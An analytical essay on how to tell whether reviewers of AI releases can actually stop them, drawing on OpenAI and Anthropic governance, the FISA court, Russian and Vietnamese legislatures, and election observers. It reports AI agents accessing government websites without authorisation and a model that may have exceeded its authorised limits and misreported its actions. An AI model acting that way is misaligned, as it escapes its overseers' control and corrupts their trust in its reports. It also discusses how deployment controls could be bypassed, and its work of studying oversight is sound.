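Microsoft, which had reportedly committed $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that deal was now in doubt. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

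The directors had the legal authority to do what they did, and no one above them could dismiss them. But the staff and those supplying the money and computing power sided with Altman, who also had another place to work. In Boix and Svolik's terms, the board revolted without enough allies.

The episode is weaker evidence about how a company would treat a refusal on safety grounds, because the directors were removing a person, not blocking a model. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also told employees very little about their reasons. If they had described a specific danger, more of the staff might have supported them. Still, anyone who had read only OpenAI's governing documents in October 2023 would have badly overestimated the board's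 power.

### Refusals that cost something

A refusal is good evidence that approval is binding if the operator wanted to go ahead, the objection came before the decision, and obeying it was expensive. The observer has to check all three conditions, because companies postpone products for many reasons, and citing safety makes them look better than citing most others.

In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, about a week before its planned launch. He said the company needed time for more safety tests and couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the model on August 5, so this postponement delayed it by about three weeks. The company had already postponed the model in June for reasons unrelated to safety, which makes it hard to know whether the model was otherwise ready. At most, OpenAI accepted a short delay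 for the sake of safety, and because Altman announced it himself, we can't tell whether a reviewer could have imposed it on him.

The next case was more disruptive. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI defines "critical" roughly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's development, expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

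In this case's favour, OpenAI had published the rule before it knew the test result, so it didn't invent a safety reason afterwards. It also acted when it couldn't rule the capability out, although waiting for proof would have been cheaper. But the test may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says that both developments added urgency to OpenAI's work on safeguards. A company also has selfish reasons to protect a model that would be very useful to thieves. The public statements don't identify anyone who objected, or anyone who wanted to go ahead and was overruled.

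In late September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's tests had raised doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its own actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers.

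This looks like the best of the three cases, because the company gave up a launch plan after researchers objected, but management may have wanted a delay anyway, or at least had little reason to resist one. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington and Altman was due to speak at the company's developer conference. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. The fault was also a commercial problem, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

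The decision is decent evidence that researchers' concerns can reach OpenAI's leaders, who sometimes act on them. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could stop a launch against the leaders' wishes. Internal records could improve the evidence, especially a dated objection from before the public incidents and a reply from someone who argued for launching.

Geo News wrote that OpenAI had abandoned the launch, while NPR wrote that the company had delayed it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, around the time that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second overall in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. The delay of about six weeks produced a safer model if OpenAI fixed the faults its researchers found, but only postponed the release if OpenAI changed little except the model's number. To find out which happened, an observer should ask for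 the results of the same tests on both versions.

### When the person who objects leaves

The resignation of David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's launch safety reports, became public on October 3, five days after the company announced the GPT-6.1 decision. His job didn't give him the power to stop a launch. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing products and then improving its safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to be run more like nuclear power plants.

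The Astra decisions partly support OpenAI's reply that it keeps improving its safety measures, but they don't fully rebut Robinson's criticism. The training pause followed unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents, which fits his description of a company that corrects itself after a failure. The GPT-6.1 decision fits less well, because OpenAI acted before the model reached the public. One way to judge the dispute would be to list the times OpenAI gave something up by refusing to proceed, and sort them by whether they came before or after an incident of the same kind.

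Robinson's criticism is more credible because he gave up his job, though people leave jobs for several reasons at once. His departure also removes an experienced critic from the process. He wrote that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees. That is partly because OpenAI has grown quickly. But if safety staff rarely stay long, few of them will have the standing to oppose an executive, for much the same reason that Guinea's defence ministers, who held office only briefly, couldn't restrain its president.

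Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a connection with Robinson's resignation, and a company may have good grounds for dismissing people who leak. Colleagues who can't see the evidence may still become more cautious about objecting, so an observer should ask them whether they have.

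### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has tried to keep its overseers independent of investors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes two sources of control set out in the company's October 26, 2026 filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a jointly owned company, carries 50.1% of the vote, leaving public shareholders with almost no control.

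The trustees have less to gain personally from a rushed release than shareholders, and investors can't vote them out. Investors also can't easily force the founders to release a profitable model they want to delay. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but can do so without losing the 50.1%. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the jointly owned company for 90 days.

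The structure offers less protection if the founders themselves want to go ahead. The Trust elects directors but doesn't approve releases, so it can stop a model only through those directors. They would then face the problem that OpenAI's board had in 2023. The Trust has a legal right, but the founders have the loyalty of many employees and the relationships with investors and computing suppliers. The Trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. An observer should find out who can amend it, how quickly, and whether the founders' 50.1% counts in that vote. If the founders could weaken the Trust during a dispute, its directors would know this when deciding whether to object.

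The founders might still obey the directors. But outsiders can only guess, as Alvarez and colleagues had to with Botswana, until they learn of a case in which directors elected by the Trust stopped something the founders wanted.

### If the company no longer needs its people

OpenAI's employees could reverse their board's decision because the company was worth little without them. Employees who want to stop a dangerous release have the same leverage, at least for now. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will erode this kind of power throughout society, even if no AI system tries to seize control.

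In their account, people keep economies and governments working in their interests partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because institutions need people to work, think and pay taxes. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, for example, so an economy that neglected them would soon have trouble functioning. If AI does the work more cheaply, strikes lose their force, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Competition speeds this up. Companies that insist on strict human oversight lose business to those that hand decisions to AI, so executives who want to keep humans in charge may not be able to afford it.

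If Kulveit and colleagues are right, approval processes could become ceremonial without anyone changing a rule. The overseer would still have the right to refuse, but the people who used to make it risky to ignore a refusal would no longer matter much to the operator.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply, accepts that most people may lose influence but doubts that everyone will. It argues that even if nobody earns a wage, people will still own the companies, land and computers, and will receive the income from them. Heads of state and the executives of AI companies will still hold formal power. If their AI systems are truthful and obedient, the systems can warn these leaders that they are losing control, and the leaders are few enough to agree on a response. The reply considers it more likely that a small number of people will hold far more power than before. It describes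 itself as rough notes, and guesses that all humans losing control despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either this outcome or a catastrophe from badly behaved AI. It adds that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good, so fewer human approvals would not necessarily be a loss.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, defended their view with two historical examples in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but became figureheads. Duvenaud concedes that he has no decisive argument that human owners would lose out in the same way, and calls this one of the vaguer parts of the theory.

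His royal example partly supports the other side. The British monarch last refused a bill more than three centuries ago but still has the right to do so, so formal authority can survive a loss of real power, if only as an empty form. But the monarch's power passed to Parliament and its ministers, who were also people. Property and law can also protect people whose labour nobody needs, as when courts enforce the pensions of retired people. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers and voters who expect to retire one day, and that no one has seen what happens to such rights when hardly anybody works.

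The dispute is about the long run, but an observer can already use it to sort the powers behind a refusal by what they depend on:

| What backs the refusal | What it depends on | If AI does most of the company's work |
|---|---|---|
| Employees threaten to leave | The company needs their labour | Probably weakens first |
| Customers threaten to leave | The company needs their money | Weakens if AI-run businesses become the main customers |
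| Directors can dismiss the chief executive | Company law, and courts that enforce it | May last, if those who run the systems obey the new chief executive |
| The overseer holds the credentials for deployment | The operator cannot deploy the model without them | May last, unless the operator can build a way round them |

If AI agents had done most of OpenAI's work in November 2023, a letter from 700 employees would have mattered less than control of the models and the computers they ran on. The directors might have won if they had held that control, but they would have lost, even without a letter, if Altman or Microsoft had held it. Automation could therefore make an overseer stronger or weaker, depending on who controls access to the systems.

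Even a safety team that holds a key needed for deployment may lose its power to block one. That power depends on how much time and effort it would take to build a deployment system that doesn't need the key. If a coding agent can build one in an afternoon, the key gives the team almost no power, unless the team also controls the weights or the computers.

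## What approval records can and cannot show

Most observers will start with the approval log, because nearly every organisation that requires sign-off already keeps one. Refusals that make an organisation give up something it wants are rare, and planted test cases take planning. The log usually contains many approvals and few refusals. Critics take this as proof that reviewers approve whatever they are given, while operators reply that their proposals were good.

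Suppose a reviewer has approved 300 proposals in a row. If 2% of proposals deserve refusal, about six of the 300 were bad. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad cases, and never refuses a good one, has a 1.6% chance of refusing any given proposal. The chance that this reviewer would refuse none of the 300 is

(1 − 0.02 × 0.8)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.8%

If 2% of cases are bad, a reviewer who catches only 5% of the bad ones has a (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)³⁰⁰, or about 74%, chance of approving 300 cases in a row. After seeing such a record, an observer who initially thought the reviewer equally likely to be careful or careless should be almost 99% sure that the reviewer is careless.

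That conclusion depends on the bad proposals reaching the reviewer. If operators expect refusals, and drop or repair so many bad proposals that only 0.1% of what they submit deserves refusal, the careful reviewer has a 79% chance of producing the same unbroken record. Operators have no reason to filter proposals for a reviewer who misses nearly all the bad ones, so the careless reviewer's chance stays at 74%. The 300 approvals are then about equally likely from either reviewer, and an observer can learn almost nothing from them about which one produced them.

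Operators withdrew or corrected five or six bad proposals under the careful reviewer but probably carried them out under the careless one. To tell the two reviewers apart, an observer needs the first versions of proposals, and should also ask for the reviewers' comments and a list of withdrawn proposals with the reason for each. Not every withdrawal is evidence of careful review, because an engineer who drops a release after the company's own tests find a fault might have done so without any review.

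Operators drop some proposals before writing them down, so approval records omit them. An observer can ask operators about these proposals, or look at what they submit when the review lapses. If they submit riskier proposals while a strict reviewer is on leave, they were probably holding back before.

### A court that approves nearly everything

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may wiretap or search people it suspects of working for foreign powers or terrorist groups. In 2013, press reports often cited the court's approval rate of over 99%. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, wrote to Congress that this rate counted only final applications.

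The government must normally send the court a draft at least a week before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the draft, often telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge may ask for more facts, plan to shorten the surveillance, or signal a refusal. The government can then amend the application, request a hearing, submit it unchanged, or drop it. The 99% figure counts only applications that get through this stage.

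The court had just begun counting the changes. Between July and September 2013, 24.4% of matters submitted changed substantively because of something the court asked or did. The count covers changes to the information in an application and to the powers the court granted. Walton cautioned that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, "can be a judgment call".

Walton also pointed out that from 2008 to 2012, ordinary American courts refused 5 of 13,593 wiretap applications. Those courts use a similar system of drafts, so near-total approval may be normal wherever applicants can learn a judge's objections in advance. The low refusal rate could also mean that ordinary judges are too lenient.

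The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) has reported the surveillance court's work for 2025 in both ways:

| Outcome in 2025 | Final applications | Proposed applications |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as submitted | 242 | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | none reported | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 250 | 257 |

The left-hand column covers applications that included electronic surveillance, and the other also covers a few for physical searches alone. The court changed or refused 3% of applications by the first count and 39% by the second.

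The second count, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, is 26% for the same kinds of application in 2024. The rise could mean that the judges became stricter or that the applications got worse. The office counts a draft that the government abandons after a warning as a full denial. It recorded none in 2024 and three in 2025, so few applications disappear at this stage. The court's measurable influence comes mostly from trimming requests that it then approves.

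The importance of these modifications is harder to judge, because a modification can be a shorter period of surveillance, stricter rules for handling the data, or just an extra reporting requirement. When Walton published the 24.4% figure, the law professor Stephen Vladeck called the data "practically useless" without knowing more about what the court had pushed back on, according to CIO. Applicants who expect cuts can also ask for more than they need, so a high modification rate could still mean little restraint. I think Vladeck is right that the figures don't show how strong the court's review is, though they do refute the claim that the court signs whatever it receives.

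A court can also change many applications and still approve inaccurate ones. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. After the auditors raised concerns, the Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of them, four of which it considered material. One application included the target's statement of support for an organisation but left out evidence that the target had made it to provoke law enforcement. The FBI was supposed to keep a file for each application supporting every factual claim, but the file was missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications.

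Lawfare described the mistakes as mostly technical, with no effect on any ruling. The Justice Department concluded that none of the 209 undermined the court's findings, but it was judging its own applications, and the inspector general took no position. The auditors also chose the 29 applications by judgement, not at random, so the results don't give an error rate for the rest. But an earlier inspector general's report, from December 2019, found significant errors or omissions in all four applications aimed at one American, and concluded that they had affected the court's ability to assess the evidence.

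The judges would probably have caught few of these errors by reading more carefully, because the court usually hears only the government's side and relies on its account of the facts. Similarly, a committee that approves AI releases might send back a quarter of safety reports for more detail and never learn that one of the test scores was wrong. An observer can check for such errors as the auditors did, by comparing the claims in a sample of approved cases with the underlying evidence.

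### Who wrote the change

Even a large change between draft and final version may have nothing to do with the reviewer. *Rethinking 'Rubber Stamps'* (Noble, 2015) gives an example from the Russian Duma. The Federal Security Service drafted a bill to widen the definition of treason, and the government introduced it in December 2008. In September 2012 the Duma approved it 449 to 0 at the first of three readings. In October the bill passed its second reading without discussion and its third reading three minutes later, and Vladimir Putin signed it in November.

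The votes look purely ceremonial. But the bill did not get its first reading for almost four years, and its text then changed by 37%, measured by how often each word appears. An observer who saw only the drafts and dates might conclude that deputies had quietly resisted.

President Dmitry Medvedev's office blocked the bill in January 2009 because it thought the wording was too broad. The bill moved forward again after Putin returned to the presidency. The amendments made it harsher, the opposite of what we would expect if the government had been making concessions to its critics. One of the deputies who sponsored them was a former security service officer. Noble suspects that the service used him to update its own bill, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

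This bill's long delay was unusual, but Noble found that amendment was the norm. In an article for The Conversation, Noble describes comparing the first and final texts of 837 bills that the Russian government or president submitted and that became law between 2008 and 2013. One two-page bill on registering aircraft grew into a 65-page document about tax. Using both statistical analysis and case studies, Noble traced the changes to disagreements within the executive, not to deputies.

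Ministers are supposed to settle these disagreements before a bill reaches the Duma, but sometimes they run out of time. In an example from Riddle, the Finance Ministry proposed making one bank the main lender to the defence industry, and the Defence Ministry and a state corporation resisted the bill in the Duma. Executive bills can also fail, and Noble's thesis documents 39 cases. A defeated government bill is therefore weak evidence of an independent parliament. Some changes have more routine causes. Noble's *Amending budget bills in the Russian State Duma* (2017) considers whether spending figures changed simply because officials had updated them.

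An AI company's records need the same scrutiny. If a model loses web browsing between the first release proposal and the last, the safety reviewers may have insisted on it, but the legal department may instead have been worried about copyright, or the engineers may have been short of servers. For each substantial change, an observer should find out who first asked for it, whether the operator resisted, and whose purposes it served. The former security officer's amendment suggests that the name on a change isn't enough to establish this. It can help to check whether the change loosens a safeguard, since the people responsible for that safeguard are unlikely to have asked for it.

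Rivalry between departments can still protect the public, just as Medvedev's office delayed a law that worried human rights activists, but the protection lasts only while the rivals disagree.

### Which reviewers object

A team's overall approval rate can hide large differences between its members. Malesky and Schuler (2010), in *Nodding or Needling*, studied such differences in Vietnam's National Assembly, which had never vetoed a law. Twice a year its delegates question ministers on live television. Malesky and Schuler coded all 776 questions from four of these sessions after the 2007 election. Only 162 of the 493 delegates asked anything, and 31% of the questions criticised a minister, a ministry or the government.

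The most critical delegates were the 67 who served full-time and had been nominated by their provinces. After adjusting for factors such as age, career and province, Malesky and Schuler predict that about 26% of such a delegate's questions would be critical, compared with 9% to 10% for other delegates. Delegates from safe seats were less critical, as were those from provinces that relied on central government money.

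Full-time delegates nominated by the central authorities were no more critical than part-timers. More time seems to have made delegates more critical only when their careers depended less on the people they were questioning. Similarly, a company that gives its reviewers longer to examine each release may gain little if the head of product decides their promotions.

The estimates count silent delegates as uncritical. When Malesky and Schuler excluded them, the advantage of full-time local delegates was no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence about who speaks up than about how critical delegates are when they speak.

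Party leaders also control how many critics there are, because they set the rules on nominations, safe seats and full-time posts. Many delegates strongly criticised the government's plan to merge a neighbouring province into Hanoi during debate, but it passed with the votes of those who had stayed silent. An observer who finds a few tough reviewers in a company should therefore check whether they can stop anything themselves or whether their colleagues can outvote them.

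Differences between reviewers are easiest to interpret if the operator assigns cases at random. Suppose two reviewers each receive 200 randomly assigned requests, and one refuses six while the other refuses none. If they were equally strict, the chance that all six refusals would come from the same person is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. They probably apply different standards, so the observer should ask what else differs between them, such as their training, their targets or who employs them. The comparison doesn't show which reviewer is right, and if managers instead send difficult requests to the more lenient reviewer, it doesn't show who is stricter either.

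### Where and why reviewers refuse

Reviewers may save their attention for dangerous requests. If they refuse 45 of 9,000 routine requests and 9 of 90 dangerous ones, they approve 99.4% of all requests but refuse one dangerous request in ten. An observer should therefore compare refusal rates for low-stakes and high-stakes requests. If reviewers refuse trivial and dangerous requests equally rarely, they probably aren't telling them apart.

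In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, users approved 97% of single permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they will refuse when the format encourages them to think. Withdrawn drafts are a less likely explanation for the 97% than for the surveillance court's record, because nobody negotiates a shell command in advance. However, a developer could train an agent to avoid commands that users tend to reject.

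But rejecting a plan takes little effort, and a rejection may often just mean "do it another way". The 39% is a sign of engagement, but we can't infer from it how many dangerous plans users stop. The 3% rejection rate for single prompts has a similar problem. If one command in a thousand is harmful, at most one rejection in thirty can be of a harmful command, even if users catch every harmful one.

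Anthropic's automated check blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, and Anthropic cites this as evidence that the check was "doing real work". This is weak evidence too, since a check that blocked commands at random would also produce many blocks.

Records of what happened after approval are more informative than approval rates because they can reveal harm that got past review. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. People who choose auto mode may also do different work.

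The reasons reviewers give can show whether they engaged with a case. In January 2025 the surveillance court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. The case raised new legal questions, so the court appointed an outside adviser before ruling. In an opinion later published with redactions (ODNI, 2025), it explained that the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each facility it wanted to monitor. A lawyer can check that reason against the statute, which wouldn't be possible if the judge had written only "insufficient justification".

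The Justice Department's count of final applications for 2025 nevertheless contains no refusals, perhaps because the government filed this application in 2024 or because the court approved the rest of it. Anyone relying on that count would have missed the most informative decision of the year.

Reasons for approval also matter, because approvals are far more common than rejections. An observer can read a random sample and judge whether the reviewer could have written each explanation without opening the case. Since reviewers can now have an AI system write a plausible explanation, it may be better to pick a few recent approvals and ask the reviewer to explain them in person.

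### How long each decision takes

Very short review times are among the most useful warnings in an approval record, because people can only read so fast. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the treatment wasn't on a list of those accepted for the diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Reviewing 300,000 claims would take 100 hours at that speed, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

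Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the software helped it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to continue. A California law passed in 2024 requires a licensed clinician, not software alone, to decide whether care is medically necessary. But Cigna's reviewers were doctors, so requiring a qualified person isn't enough if nobody checks how that person decides.

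Cigna's defence is somewhat persuasive, because a doctor may need only a moment to confirm that a billing code isn't on a list. But if the software has already made that comparison correctly, the doctor's signature adds nothing to it.

The 20-second reviews of military targets are more disputed. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they mostly just confirmed that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

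Both accounts could be partly true, since the rules may have required an examination that some officers didn't carry out. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous testimony, and outsiders have no logs to check it against.

An observer of an AI company may be able to estimate review times without leaks or a detailed log. Three reviewers who each spend two hours a day on approvals and together approve 2,000 requests a day have at most about 11 seconds per request on average. If a typical request takes a minute to read, the reviewers can't be reading most of them.

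Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, because a request may sit open on someone's screen during lunch. Averages can also hide variation, so it's better to check whether reviewers spend longer on difficult cases and whether they open the evidence. It also helps to compare this month with the first month, because people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, according to *Signals in the Noise*. If a reviewer used to take ten minutes over a 400-line code change and now takes eight seconds, the same as for a one-line fix, they have almost certainly stopped reading the code.

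## Judging outside auditors and published reports

An operator usually keeps its own approval log and decides who may read it. An outside auditor helps, but then everyone else has to decide whether to trust the auditor. Governments that hold doubtful elections have dealt with outside observers for decades. Some observers have apparently reduced fraud, but some governments have found observers who will overlook it.

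### What observers changed in Armenia

Election observers' effect on fraud is hard to measure because they often go where they expect trouble. The polling stations they visit may then look worse than the rest even if their presence prevents some fraud. Susan Hyde avoided this problem by studying Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which international observers were assigned to polling stations almost at random, though not as part of an experiment. The stations with and without observers should therefore have been much alike otherwise.

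Good Authority, a political science site, quotes Hyde's finding that the incumbent's average first-round vote share was about 6 percentage points lower at the polling stations with observers. He finished only 0.52 points short of avoiding a second round. If observers had covered a tenth of the voters, a 6-point loss there would have lowered his national share by 0.6 points, enough to force the run-off. Hyde concludes more cautiously that the observers "may have been responsible" for it.

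That conclusion assumes that observers did not affect the stations they didn't visit. Suppose they watched half the stations, and party workers responded by moving false votes worth 3 points from those stations to the other half. The gap would be 6 points, but the national result would be the same as without observers. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* also warns that the observers' presence might cause the gap indirectly, for reasons unrelated to fraud. For example, opposition supporters may feel safer voting with foreigners in the room.

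An auditor of an AI company could use the method by sitting in on a random half of the company's code reviews and announcing whether they will attend only as each review begins. If reviewers object twice as often when the auditor is present, the reviews the auditor sees don't represent the others well. The auditor would also have to check whether engineers withdraw difficult changes when they see the auditor and resubmit them later.

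### Observers who come to praise

Inviting election observers has become the norm for countries that are not established democracies, according to International IDEA's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. A government that refuses them looks as if it has something to hide, so even one that plans to cheat has a reason to invite observers, and it can choose which ones.

*Zombies Ahead* (Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) reports that the number of high-quality election monitoring organisations has levelled off, while low-quality "zombie" monitors keep multiplying. *Out of the Shadows* (Debre and Morgenbesser, 2017) calls such groups "shadow" observers, which look like professional observers but endorse flawed elections. Bush and colleagues argue that the spread of these groups has much to do with international politics, and expect a country to be more likely to host them if it has ties with autocratic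 powers that promote them or belongs to a regional organisation of authoritarian states.

Friendly election observers can help a government even when other observers are critical. In a survey experiment in Turkey, people who saw conflicting verdicts on an election thought more highly of the election than people who saw only the criticism, and were less inclined to support protests afterwards. An AI company that receives a damaging audit could therefore benefit from commissioning a second, more favorable one, even if the second doesn't refute the first.

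One way to identify a weak monitor is to see whether it publishes its reports. *Zombies Ahead* checks its main results with an alternative definition, given in its supporting information, that counts an election monitor as low-quality if more than two-thirds of its reports are missing. This measure is crude, but it doesn't require anyone to judge the elections themselves. For AI, an observer could count how many of the audits that companies have announced led to a public report.

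Professional observers can also be inconsistent. The Monkey Cage's *Do international observers go easy on African elections* (2018) describes an analysis of more than 600 national elections in 138 countries between 1991 and 2012, which found that Western observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than in elections of the same quality elsewhere. The comparison depends on an independent measure of election quality, which could have errors. The finding is still a reason to compare how an auditor describes similar faults at different companies. An auditor is applying two standards if it calls a gap in monitoring "material" at a small developer and a similar gap "an opportunity for improvement" at its largest client.

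### When publicity silences the overseer

Publishing accurate information about overseers can also make them less effective. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) tested this in Vietnam's National Assembly. Transcripts of its question sessions with ministers were already public, but they were long and hard to find. The researchers and several assistants took over a month to work out how each delegate had performed.

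They persuaded VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, to give 144 randomly chosen delegates a web page each. Another 318 delegates formed the comparison group. During the session of May and June 2010, each page carried the delegate's speeches and questions, along with a scorecard that the newspaper updated daily. The scorecard showed how many of the delegate's questions criticised government policy, and how the delegate compared with the highest, average and lowest scorers. Donors who pay for such projects in autocracies hope that publicity will make delegates work harder, as it sometimes does in democracies.

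On average, nothing happened. Exposed delegates asked about as many questions as the others, and the share that were critical didn't change significantly either.

The researchers then looked at delegates whose constituents were more likely to read the pages, as measured by internet subscriptions per 100 residents. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about eight, the estimates imply that exposure led a delegate to ask roughly one question fewer than in the previous session, relative to the comparison group. The share of a delegate's questions that criticized the government fell by about 12 percentage points. Exposed delegates in well-connected provinces also gave more speeches about bills, which show effort but rarely embarrass a minister.

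This part of the evidence is weaker than the rest. The researchers assigned the web pages at random, but not internet access, so something else about the big cities could explain the pattern. They adjusted for wealth, population and several other differences between provinces. But the estimated effect of each additional internet subscription on the number of questions was only about a third as large when they compared the session with the average of the previous five instead of just the one before. The assembly as a whole was not unusually timid that summer, when it rejected a $56 billion high-speed railway sponsored by the prime minister. It had never before voted down a proposal from the prime minister or president.

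In the following year's election, in 2011, exposed delegates were about 10 percentage points less likely to keep their seats, wherever they came from. This was mostly because party and government bodies didn't nominate them again. Those bodies renominated only about 36% of all delegates, and exposed delegates were 9.5 points less likely to be among them. If publicity made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

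Voters seem to have had little to do with it. Districts with exposed candidates had no more spoiled ballots than others, and their residents reported no higher turnout. Among exposed delegates who stood again, those who had asked more questions tended to get harder districts, while among delegates without a web page, those who had asked more tended to get slightly easier ones. Malesky and colleagues call the findings about districts tentative, partly because delegates who foresaw the danger had already gone quiet. But the findings fit the idea that leaders valued criticism as long as few citizens noticed who was making it.

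A pilot study of a similar scorecard in Uganda, which holds competitive elections, found that the members it covered were 50% more likely to take part in later parliamentary sessions. The two countries differ in many ways, but the most likely reason for the contrast is that voters could punish Ugandan members, while Vietnamese delegates depended on the leaders they were questioning.

Suppose an AI company publishes how many releases each of its safety reviewers has opposed. Customers may admire the strictest reviewer, but the head of product, who decides on promotions, can see who made the company look reckless. Publishing the committee's decision and reasons, without saying who argued for what, would be safer. According to Malesky and colleagues, most countries with open-information laws similarly keep the advice behind a decision confidential until officials have carried it out, so that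 advisers can be candid. But outsiders then can't tell whether anyone objected, so an auditor should be able to read the full record.

The comparison with Vietnam is weaker for reviewers who could easily find another job, because their employer has less power over them. It applies more directly to auditors, because when a firm publishes a harsh report on one AI company, every other company learns what to expect if it hires that firm.

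### What companies have agreed to, and what the law requires

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the US administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the problems they find get fixed.

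This chain of oversight is sensible on paper, but it is voluntary. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each signatory company committed to forming its internal team, hiring an auditor and announcing a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee by the same date. No date applies to the audits themselves, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, before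 any auditing began. The auditor would also start work a month before the minimum standards were due.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the audits, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter standards, but anyone can read the accord to check whether it omits these points.

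State laws are firmer about publication. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) compares the Illinois law with New York's and California's.

| Arrangement | When it applies | Main terms |
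|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 (voluntary) |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits |

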